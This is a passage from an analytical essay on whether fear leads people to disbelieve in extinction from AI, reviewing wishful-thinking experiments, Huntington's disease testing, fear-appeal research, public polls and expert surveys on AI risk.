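Participants knew beforehand which direction was dangerous. When it was left, a patch leaning left brought a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, and a patch leaning right brought none. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they did best by reporting what they saw. Anyone inclined to believe no shock was coming would make more mistakes on dangerous patches and fewer on harmless ones. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the percentage of correct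 answers on harmless patches minus the percentage on dangerous ones. They kept switching which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a difference.

The other experiments ran online and used money instead of shocks.

| Experiment | People | Threat | What people had to judge | Wishful thinking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one striped patch | 4.1 |
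| 2 | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one striped patch | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Losing £1 | Overall tilt of eight patches shown in turn | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Losing £1 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Losing £0.50 | Tilt of one striped patch | About 14 |
| 5, gain version | 300 | Missing a gain of £0.50 | Tilt of one striped patch | About −5 |

In the first four experiments, people averaged 78.1% correct on harmless patterns and 69.8% on dangerous ones. Random guessing would score 50%, so the threat cut their advantage over guessing by nearly a third. In all four, the gap was wider when the pattern was harder to read. When the threat was a shock, the gap was about 2.5 percentage points for the easy and medium patterns and 8 for the hardest.

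Distraction doesn't explain this. Compared with trials without any threat, participants were less accurate on dangerous patterns but more accurate on harmless ones, and distraction can't improve accuracy. The 81% of participants who correctly said afterwards that answering "harmless" didn't prevent a loss showed nearly as much wishful thinking as the rest (8.3 points against 9.7), so a mistaken belief that it did is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

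The bias in belief is smaller than the gap in accuracy suggests. If half the patterns are dangerous, people with these average scores report danger 46% of the time instead of 50%. The shock experiment came closest of the five to measuring credence. Participants also said how confident they were, and the payment scheme rewarded honest answers. On average they gave a 48.6% chance that the pattern was dangerous, when the true figure was 50%.

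### Whether anxiety is the cause

If anxiety produces wishful thinking, more anxiety should produce more of it. In the second experiment, people rated their anxiety about losing money at 3.39 out of 5 when they could lose £0.10 at a time and 4.15 when they could lose £5. Wishful thinking rose by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of about 6. Larger losses made people more anxious without clearly making them less willing to see the danger, so it is hard to extrapolate from how people respond to a mild shock to how they respond to the prospect of human extinction.

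The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a loss pattern appeared. The other gained £0.50 whenever a gain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but only the loss group showed wishful thinking. People in the gain group were slightly better at recognizing the patterns that brought them nothing.

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that losses are special, plausibly because they cause anxiety and fear. The loss group reported more anxiety, at 3.32 against 2.88. But wishful thinking changed by about 19 points with that 0.44 difference in anxiety, and hardly changed with the larger difference of 0.76 in the second experiment. Something about losing money besides the amount of anxiety may therefore matter. The gain group may also have been hedging, since anyone who correctly answered "no gain" had a chance of the accuracy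 bonus as consolation. The reversal was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-takers.

More anxious individuals showed somewhat more wishful thinking, though the relation was only marginally significant in the full sample. The researchers point out that it could have been positive or negative, because people prone to anxiety have more reason to deceive themselves, but people who are good at deceiving themselves end up calm. So asking sceptics whether AI frightens them may not reveal much, since a sceptic who has talked herself out of her fear would say no, as would one who never felt any.

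### A formula for wishful thinking

Engelmann and colleagues model wishful thinking as a trade-off. A person forms an honest belief from the evidence, then shifts it to feel better about the future. The shift relieves anxiety, but it lowers the chance of earning the accuracy bonus, and believing something against the evidence takes mental effort. The model predicts that the amount of wishful thinking will be

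*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ(*s*))

- *W* is how much more strongly the person believes the correct answer when the pattern is harmless than when it is dangerous.
- σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating harm.
- *q* is the chance that the harm follows if the pattern is dangerous, which was one in three in the first four experiments.
- *Z* is how bad the harm is.
- *M* is the size of the prize for accuracy.
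- *s* is how clear the evidence is, and λ(*s*) is how hard it is to believe something else. Clearer evidence makes λ larger.

The formula comes from weighing relief from anxiety against the penalty for shifting a belief. A shift of *x* relieves σ*qZx* of anxiety and carries a penalty of (*M*/2 + λ)*x*². The person does best at *x* = σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ), because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the relief. *W* is twice this, because the person's belief in the correct answer falls by *x* when the pattern is dangerous and rises by *x* when it is harmless.

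Suppose σ*qZ* is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. With a prize of 1, *W* is 0.2 / (1 + 1) = 0.10. Someone whose honest confidence in the correct answer would be 70% is then 75% sure of it if that answer is harmless and 65% sure if it is dangerous. With no prize, *W* is 0.2 / 1 = 0.20, and those figures become 80% and 60%.

Most people gain almost nothing from being right about AI extinction. The retired nurse will win no prize for an accurate estimate, and no AI company will change its plans because of her beliefs, so her *M* is close to zero. The evidence is also ambiguous enough for experts to disagree, which makes λ small. If Maria's honest estimate of the chance of extinction is 20%, then with the numbers above she would lower it to 15% with a prize of 1 and to 10% with none. If the evidence were vaguer and λ fell to 0.25, her estimate would fall to zero.

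But those numbers are invented, and the experiments didn't support the formula's predictions about *M* and *Z*. In the first three experiments, larger bonuses, in one case 200 times larger, made people concentrate harder but did not reduce their wishful thinking. Larger losses didn't clearly increase it. If *Z* had the effect the formula predicts, hardly anyone could believe in something as bad as extinction, yet Bengio does, while constantly thinking of his grandchild.

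Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a revised model in which people can deceive themselves without difficulty up to a limit but cannot go beyond it. The limit is lower when the evidence is clearer. A bonus can still reduce wishful thinking if it leads people to gather better evidence. In the dot experiment, people had up to 40 seconds to look at each picture. Those who sometimes counted the dots showed less wishful thinking when the bonus was larger. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking.

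On this version, the nurse's lack of a stake matters because it gives her little reason to study the subject. Studying it might not help her much, because reading about AI doesn't settle whether it will kill everyone the way counting dots settles which colour is in the majority. The fear explanation is most plausible here, because the ambiguity that lets experts disagree would also give a frightened person plenty of room to believe what is comfortable. But the people in Amsterdam had already felt the shock and knew it was real, whereas someone who finds AI extinction absurd from the start has little anxiety to relieve.

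### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. A blood test can show for certain whether someone has the gene, but few people at risk take it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who were untested when they joined. About 7% took the test over the next ten years, although the laboratory charge was only $200 to $300.

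At regular visits, examiners looked for signs of the disease without telling participants what they concluded. Participants estimated the chance that they carried the gene on a scale from 0 to 100. As the real probability rose from 50% to nearly 100%, their average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among untested people whom the examiners were at least 99% sure had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance they carried the gene. Untested people also behaved as if they were healthy. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they didn't, while uncertain people retired at the same rate as those who were sure they didn't carry it.

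Oster and colleagues explain this with a model related to Engelmann's, in which people choose comforting beliefs as long as they haven't seen a test result. But Huntington's disease can also damage the parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, describe studies in which patients underestimated their own difficulties but judged other people's accurately. In another study, all the participants already knew that they carried the gene, so they couldn't have been protecting a belief that they had escaped the disease. Half of those who developed visible symptoms failed to notice them at first.

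Klinowski and Paulsen also found that the share of people who reported no chance of carrying the gene was highest among those with the most obvious signs, whereas the model of chosen optimism predicts that this share should never rise with risk. The most striking figures, those for people with obvious signs, are therefore the weakest evidence for wishful thinking. Oster and colleagues had considered whether the disease left people too confused to answer, and argued against this because even people with mild signs barely raised their estimates. That argument is less convincing against impaired awareness, which may begin ten years or more before diagnosis.

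People with few signs of the disease provide a cleaner test. On average, they put their chance of having the gene at about 40%, when it was really about 50%. Some of that gap may be justified, because someone who reaches 60 without symptoms is right to think the gene less likely. People were also more likely to get tested as signs appeared, so fear of bad news didn't stop everyone from finding out.

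### People who live near nuclear plants

Some surveys have found that people who live near a nuclear plant worry about it less than people farther away. A proponent of the fear explanation could call this denial, since it must be unpleasant to live beside something you think might kill you. Familiarity could also explain it, since the neighbours have seen the plant run for years without an accident and may know people who work there. Or the most worried people may have moved away or never moved in. Jobs at the plant could also make residents like it, and the affect heuristic would then lower their ratings of its risk.

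A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Following the same people from before construction would show whether individuals become calmer or the worried ones leave. If individuals become calmer, the timing might help show why. Familiarity should build slowly over years of safe operation, while denial should begin as soon as people realize they are stuck with the plant. Without such evidence, the neighbours' lack of concern does little to support the fear explanation.

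### Warnings that offer no remedy

Health campaigners often use fear appeals, which are messages meant to frighten people into following advice, such as a picture of a diseased lung in an anti-smoking advertisement. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals fail. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* sets out its steps. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the advice. Otherwise, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they follow the advice. If they doubt either, they reject the message and use denial and avoidance to control their fear instead of the danger.

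A warning about AI extinction describes the most severe outcome possible and gives most listeners little to do about it. The model therefore predicts that people who find the warning credible will respond with denial. It also allows for ordinary sceptics, who judge the threat improbable at the first step and never become frightened. Both groups reject the warning, so rejection alone can't show whether fear caused it.

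*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved people towards the recommended attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put the average person who saw one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

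They also tested terror management theory, on which Trippenbach and colleagues base their account of the public's indifference to AI. Messages that mentioned death were not reliably less effective. When the advice threatened a source of self-esteem, such as telling keen sunbathers to stop tanning, the average effect was −0.11 with a mention of death and 0.48 without one. That is the direction the theory predicts, but both figures are very uncertain because they come from 18 and 6 samples, respectively. If the difference is real, it might also apply to AI researchers, since hearing that their work may kill everyone could similarly threaten their self-esteem.

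Other researchers think that fear appeals can backfire. *Threatening communication*, by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, analysed six studies that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people did. Threat changed behaviour, by 0.31 standard deviations, only when people had an effective remedy they could use. When they didn't, according to *Reactions to threatening health messages*, the effect of threat was negative and "almost significant", which hints at backfire but rests on very few studies. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

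None of these outcomes shows whether people believe in the threat, since a smoker who throws away a leaflet may fully accept that smoking kills. An earlier synthesis by Witte and Mike Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), comes closer to measuring belief because it covers perceived susceptibility, or how likely people think the harm is to happen to them. Strong fear appeals produced high perceived susceptibility, the opposite of what the fear explanation predicts. However, the messages often contained facts about the risk, so people may have been responding to those rather than to the fear. Witte and Allen also found the most defensive responses when strong fear came with little assurance about a remedy.

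Most of this research concerned threats that had a remedy, whether or not the message emphasized it. Smokers who read about lung cancer know that they could quit. Nobody has a proven way to prevent extinction from AI, so even the messages without assurances are a milder case than warnings about AI extinction.

### Why some threats seem less likely and others more likely

Engelmann and colleagues found that people underestimated a threat, whereas Harris found that people thought a poisonous apple more likely than a sour one. Several differences between the experiments might explain the different results.

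| Possible reason | Severity experiments | Wishful-thinking experiments | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the harm is real | Mostly imagined, but real money in the £5 games | Real shocks and losses | Indirectly, in the £5 games |
| Whether anyone can prevent it | Probably in the orchard, not in the £5 games | No | Only for the severity effect |
| What people have to judge | The probability of an outcome | Which of two patterns appeared | Partly, with confidence ratings |

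Real harm doesn't seem to be enough to produce wishful thinking. Players in the £5 games could lose real money and had no control over the draw, much like the people in Engelmann's second experiment. Yet neither game lowered their estimates, perhaps because the stakes didn't make them anxious enough.

Control is a better-supported explanation, but the evidence covers only what happens when it is removed. When the farmer could no longer protect his daughter, the severity effect mostly disappeared but did not turn into wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues never gave anyone control, so they can't say whether it would have made a difference.

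Earlier research had found that people make hopeful guesses while keeping a realistic sense of the odds. Most of Engelmann's participants only made guesses, but confidence ratings in the shock experiment showed a bias of about the same size, which suggests that people's beliefs had shifted too. The difference can't be that one task was visual either, because people also judged the orchard by eye.

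Ambiguity may matter more. Players in the £5 games knew what was in the bag and only had to work out the odds, while a patch that flashes for 0.15 seconds leaves people unsure what they saw. Engelmann and colleagues showed that ambiguity increases wishful thinking, but neither they nor Harris tested whether ambiguity can reverse the severity effect.

AI extinction combines features of both kinds of experiment. Most people can't prevent it and the evidence is ambiguous, as with the striped patches. But people have to imagine the harm, which may be years away, and when they state a credence they are estimating a probability, as participants did for the orchard. Engelmann and colleagues propose a useful experiment in which people could pay to avert the shock. If that option reduced wishful thinking, a minister who could delay a dangerous AI system should be less prone to it than the nurse.

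## How people respond to AI extinction scenarios

The experiments on fear and belief used shocks, apples and small sums of money, and no participant had to consider human extinction. Whether their results apply to AI depends partly on how much people dread extinction from AI, and partly on how hearing the warning affects their estimates of the risk.

### Whether people dread AI as they dread nuclear power

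Nobody seems to have used Fischhoff and colleagues' 1978 rating scales to measure where AI falls on the dread and unknown-risk factors. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which groups American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits, describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", but the researchers took this from theory and didn't measure it.

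AI's position would also depend on what people rated. "Extinction caused by AI" would, by definition, score near the maximum for fatal consequences and for killing many people at once. "Artificial intelligence" is a fairer counterpart to "nuclear power", but many people would rate it with chatbots in mind.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in the spring which words described their feelings about advances in AI, and let them choose several. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". When asked about AI's effects on society, 46% expected them to be negative and 31% positive. This mild dislike could raise the perceived risk of AI through the affect heuristic, but it is much weaker than dread.

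Pollsters have compared AI with nuclear weapons, though not with nuclear power. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Another early YouGov poll found that about 70% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Fewer Americans evidently worried about extinction from AI than from nuclear weapons at the time, but AI has advanced a great deal since.

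In the poll that included nuclear weapons, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction from AI, a higher share than among people who never used them. If using chatbots made AI seem safer, frequent users would probably be less concerned. However, people who never used AI were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, so they may just worry less about extinction in general.

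### Extinction as an abstract idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn about AI extinction, thought that the subject usually arouses too little feeling. *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) starts from experiments in which people's concern barely grew with the number of victims. In one, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. He argues that people judge extinction even less well than other large losses because they switch to the way of thinking they use for novels and philosophy, so someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

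If Yudkowsky is right, people should be able to agree that extinction is likely without changing their other opinions or priorities much. Several polls fit this. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% said that AI would probably cause human extinction. Only 6% of all respondents put AI among their two most important issues, and even among those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did.

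Saying that voters "don't care" overstates their indifference. A voter who expects extinction in 50 years may still put this month's rent first, or may doubt that any politician can do much about AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

People's answers also fit together poorly. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll in which 63% of respondents thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. In the same poll, 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Because these figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have given both answers. Both could be true, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than themselves,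 but many of these respondents had probably not considered whether their answers were consistent.

If people feel as detached from extinction as Yudkowsky describes, fear can't be why most sceptics reject it, and dread can't be making it seem much more likely. But his description doesn't fit everyone. Bengio describes feeling dread, and by the end of September 2026 more than a third of Americans told pollsters they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival.

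### Estimates before and after a warning

If extinction warnings frighten people into disbelief, their estimates of the risk should fall when they hear one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

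Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody did much to stop the companies. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

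The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median makes the shift look larger than it was, because the share of people who answered 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

The less people had known about the subject, the more their estimates rose.

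| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers matter most here, because the arguments were new to them and they had little time to get used to the idea. None of the 15 lowered their estimate, and their confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people.

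The Harvard survey counts only against a fear effect large enough to outweigh an hour of argument. Nobody measured fear. If the arguments raised newcomers' estimates by 17 points and fear lowered them by 5, the result would be the same 12-point rise as if the arguments had added 12 points and fear had no effect. People who can't bear to think about extinction also probably don't spend an evening at a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and the audience's average estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke. There was no control group, so some of the rise may have come from a wish to agree with Soares, who also co-wrote the study.

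Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided some of these problems with three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. They mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign that it does.

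The researchers also found that the headlines about existential threats made AI seem more capable of causing such catastrophes. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

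The effects are small, and the measure only approximates credence because people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but never will might give a high rating. In the later experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years, but their article gives no figure for how the headlines changed those answers about existential threats. The headlines were also a kind of evidence, since a reader might reasonably take the danger more seriously on learning that newspapers report it. Still, these readers had not chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and on average the warnings made them take the danger slightly more seriously.

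Another result that fits Yudkowsky's argument is that people gave existential threats about the same score as present harms and benefits when they rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened. The ten-point scale may have left too little room to rate the end of humanity far above misinformation, but people could have given misinformation a lower score.

### Likelihood, worry and priority in national polls

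Polls on AI extinction give very different results, partly because pollsters may ask how likely extinction is, how worried people are, or whether preventing it should be a priority. Public First polled Americans for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, and Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) gives the full breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a poll later that month on how concerned people were. MarketingProfs describes an earlier YouGov poll on the same subject.

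| Measure | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | 53% think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity |
| Likelihood | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% think extinction from AI is likely |
| Size of the risk | Public First, September 2026 | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| Worry | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% concerned that AI will end the human race |
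| Worry | YouGov, November–December 2024 | 36% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| Worry | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned |
| Priority | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 70% agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority |
| Priority | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% put AI among their top two issues |

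None of these pollsters asked for a probability. Maria, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, might tell Yahoo's pollsters that it is unlikely and Public First's that the risk is large. Tom, who puts it at 1 in 10,000, could honestly say that he is very concerned, because respondents aren't told whether to take the low probability into account. The two results on priority differ so much because people can agree that something matters without leaving other issues out, as they must when choosing two top issues.

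News coverage tends to blur these measures. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses "fear" to describe the 63% who told Public First that the risk was at least moderate. Similarly, the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments "amplified fears", though the published result concerns what people thought AI was capable of.

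Despite the polls' differences, disbelief looks less common in them than proponents of the fear explanation suggest. PauseAI holds that most people first respond to the subject with ridicule and denial, but only 7% of respondents told Public First that there was no risk at all. Many of those who saw a small risk, or weren't sure, may also count as sceptics. But a large part of the public already accepts that AI might destroy humanity, and the question in their case is why they do so little about it.

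### The alarm of September 2026

Public First took its poll within a week of Coxon's resignation on September 8 and Hubinger's statement that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios called the response an online panic and noted that prominent figures had been giving similar odds for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%.

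The more visible response to the warning in Hubinger's post was alarm, though one would expect millions of people to have shrugged it off if such warnings usually produced denial. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, arranged a briefing for other senators. Some readers dismissed the post as fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. PauseAI would regard this dismissal as a comforting excuse, but it is also reasonable to suspect a company in that position.

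It is less clear whether the episode changed what people believe. Millions of people can view a post without being persuaded by it, and none of the September polls repeats an earlier question about extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% is twice YouGov's 36% from late 2024, but Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to feel than concern that it will end the human race. YouGov (2025) also repeated its own question after March 2025 and found that concern had started to rise before Coxon resigned.

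Quinnipiac did repeat one question about AI in general, and in September 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. So the alarm doesn't seem to have made people much gloomier about AI's effect on their own lives, though it may have changed their views on extinction.

When Quinnipiac asked people who were worried about AI which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but would rather slow development than stop it.

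### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues, who expect the public to dismiss talk of extinction because it reminds them of death, also tried to find out which messages would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

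Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win laws, such as requirements for safety testing, that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

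The ranking is useful to a campaigner, but it doesn't show what people believe, since people may think a petition is more likely to protect jobs than to stop a superintelligence. The method also only compares the messages with each other, so the ranking could be the same whether all 18 moved people to act or none did.

The ranking also doesn't support the idea that reminders of death put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although they are almost as grim. In the researchers' focus groups, people who discussed children kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, the theme of children should have done worse too. It seems more likely that people respond to harms they can picture happening to someone they know, which is another explanation the researchers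 offer. They acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management theory applies to AI.

Events have also weakened part of the case made by Trippenbach and colleagues. They wrote in November 2025 that warnings of extinction had failed to hold the public's attention, citing the very low number of online searches for "AI extinction". Ten months later, a warning of extinction dominated the news for days, and in a Public First poll 48% of Americans said companies should pause work on more advanced AI, while 31% wanted them to continue. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that people who tell a pollster they favour a pause may not campaign for one.

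### AI experts and the public

Proponents of the fear explanation often have AI researchers in mind, since researchers know the technology and many still doubt it will kill everyone. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave 119 academic AI experts the statements from their German survey. The table uses the same scale from −100 to +100, on which a negative expectation means people leaned towards "will not happen".

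| In ten years, AI... | Expectation, experts | Expectation, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | +23 | +39 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 | +16 | +49 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25 | +13 | +19 | +35 |

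Experts were far more doubtful than the public that AI would destroy humanity, although they generally expected more of the 71 developments to happen. They also rated this outcome worse, giving it an overall value of −81, compared with the public's −43. A proponent of the fear explanation could point out that experts both disliked the idea more and believed it less.

But the same experts expected other things they disliked almost as much. They scored "divides society" at −78 for value and +44 for expectation, and "supervises our private life" at −67 and +61. If they tended to disbelieve whatever they found unpleasant, they should have doubted these too. Wishful thinking might apply only to mortal danger, but the experts may instead have thought that ten years was too soon for extinction and that surveillance had already begun.

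The figures for experts are rough. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so about 25 of them rated each statement. Most worked in Germany, and 62 of the 119 called themselves well-informed or said they had only basic knowledge. Proponents most often question the motives of employees at leading AI companies, who are a different group from these experts.

Researchers seemed less dismissive in a larger 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of 16.2%, that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The typical researcher was therefore much less worried than the Harvard audience, but still considered such an outcome possible. To apply the fear explanation to these researchers, one has to show why fear would lead them to say 5% rather than 50%, which is harder than explaining a flat refusal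 to consider the idea.

Experts also differ in which AI risks worry them most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them over the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%. An expert who seems unconcerned about extinction may be worrying about a different risk.

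Tech workers do not seem less worried about extinction than other Americans, though we would expect them to be if a threat to their careers made people reject the danger. YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that AI would do so, compared with 36% overall. But a programmer at a bank has much less to lose than someone whose life's work is building advanced AI, and people who follow AI closely have probably heard more of the warnings.

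Experts differ from the public in what they know, how much they like AI and what they stand to lose, so a gap between the two groups can't show which of these differences matters. It would be more informative to compare researchers with similar knowledge but different stakes, such as academics without industry funding and employees who own shares in an AI company. Nobody has asked either group how much the prospect of extinction frightens them.

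## Whether the evidence on dread defeats the charge against sceptics

Nobody has measured how frightened sceptics are, so anyone who blames their disbelief on fear has to argue from general psychology. The full argument has four premises.

1. The prospect of extinction from AI frightens people who hear about it.
2. People tend to disbelieve in prospects that frighten them.
3. Fear is the best explanation of why this sceptic disbelieves in AI extinction.
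4. A belief deserves less trust if fear caused it.

The conclusion is that this sceptic's disbelief deserves less trust. "This sceptic" could be Pinker, the retired nurse or anyone else.

Proponents seldom spell all this out, and some claim less. In his 2008 chapter on biases, Yudkowsky suggests that extinction is such an unpleasant prospect that people may look harder for reasons to think it won't happen than for reasons to think it will. He lists this last among about ten possible reasons why people do so little about such risks, and most of the others have nothing to do with fear.

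Sceptics can reply with the research on dread.

1. People rate hazards as riskier when they dread them.
2. People dread extinction from AI.
3. Fear should therefore make people more likely to believe in AI extinction.
4. So it is false that people tend to disbelieve in prospects that frighten them.

If the reply worked, it would remove the charge's premise that connects fear with disbelief. The reply fails, but that doesn't make the premise true.

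### From dreaded hazards to belief in extinction

On average, people rate dreaded hazards as riskier, but a rating is not a credence, as the German AI survey and the example of Maria and Tom showed. Dread could raise people's ratings of a hazard without changing their credences.

Nuclear power is also a poor model for AI extinction, because nobody doubts that nuclear plants exist. People who dread them can argue about how likely an accident is and how many it would kill, but they can't relieve their dread by deciding that reactors aren't real. The AI scenario is itself in dispute. To believe it, a person has to accept that someone will build a sufficiently powerful system, that people will lose control of it, and that it will then kill everyone.

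Suppose someone gives these steps probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the previous step has happened. Their credence in extinction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Fear might make an uncontrolled AI seem deadlier, raising the last probability to 60%, but also make the person keener to believe that nobody will ever build one, lowering the first to 30%. Their credence would then be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 7%, so they would find superintelligent AI more terrible than before but extinction less likely. Studies of existing technologies can't show how often this happens, because those technologies had already been built and participants couldn't deny that step.

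The claim that people dread AI extinction can mean that they think it would be dreadful or that they feel dread about it. Almost everyone would agree that it would be dreadful, but far fewer people feel dread, and sceptics may feel none because they already disbelieve in the risk. Sunstein (2001) similarly observes in *The Laws of Fear* that people don't dread an attack by unicorns or Martians but do dread cancer, partly because the risk of getting it is not so low.

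A sceptic who puts rogue AI in the same category as Martians is calm because of what he believes. So sceptics can't present him as someone who disbelieves despite his fear, and proponents can't say that fear made him disbelieve unless they can show that he was frightened earlier and talked himself out of it.

Fear's effect on the credence of people who do feel it is also uncertain. The severity effect suggests a small increase, at least when they can still act, whereas Engelmann and colleagues found that people under threat became worse at seeing danger. Neither result comes from research on dread ratings or concerns extinction. The premise that people tend to disbelieve frightening prospects is therefore unproven, but the dread research hasn't refuted it.

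### A thousand frightened hearers

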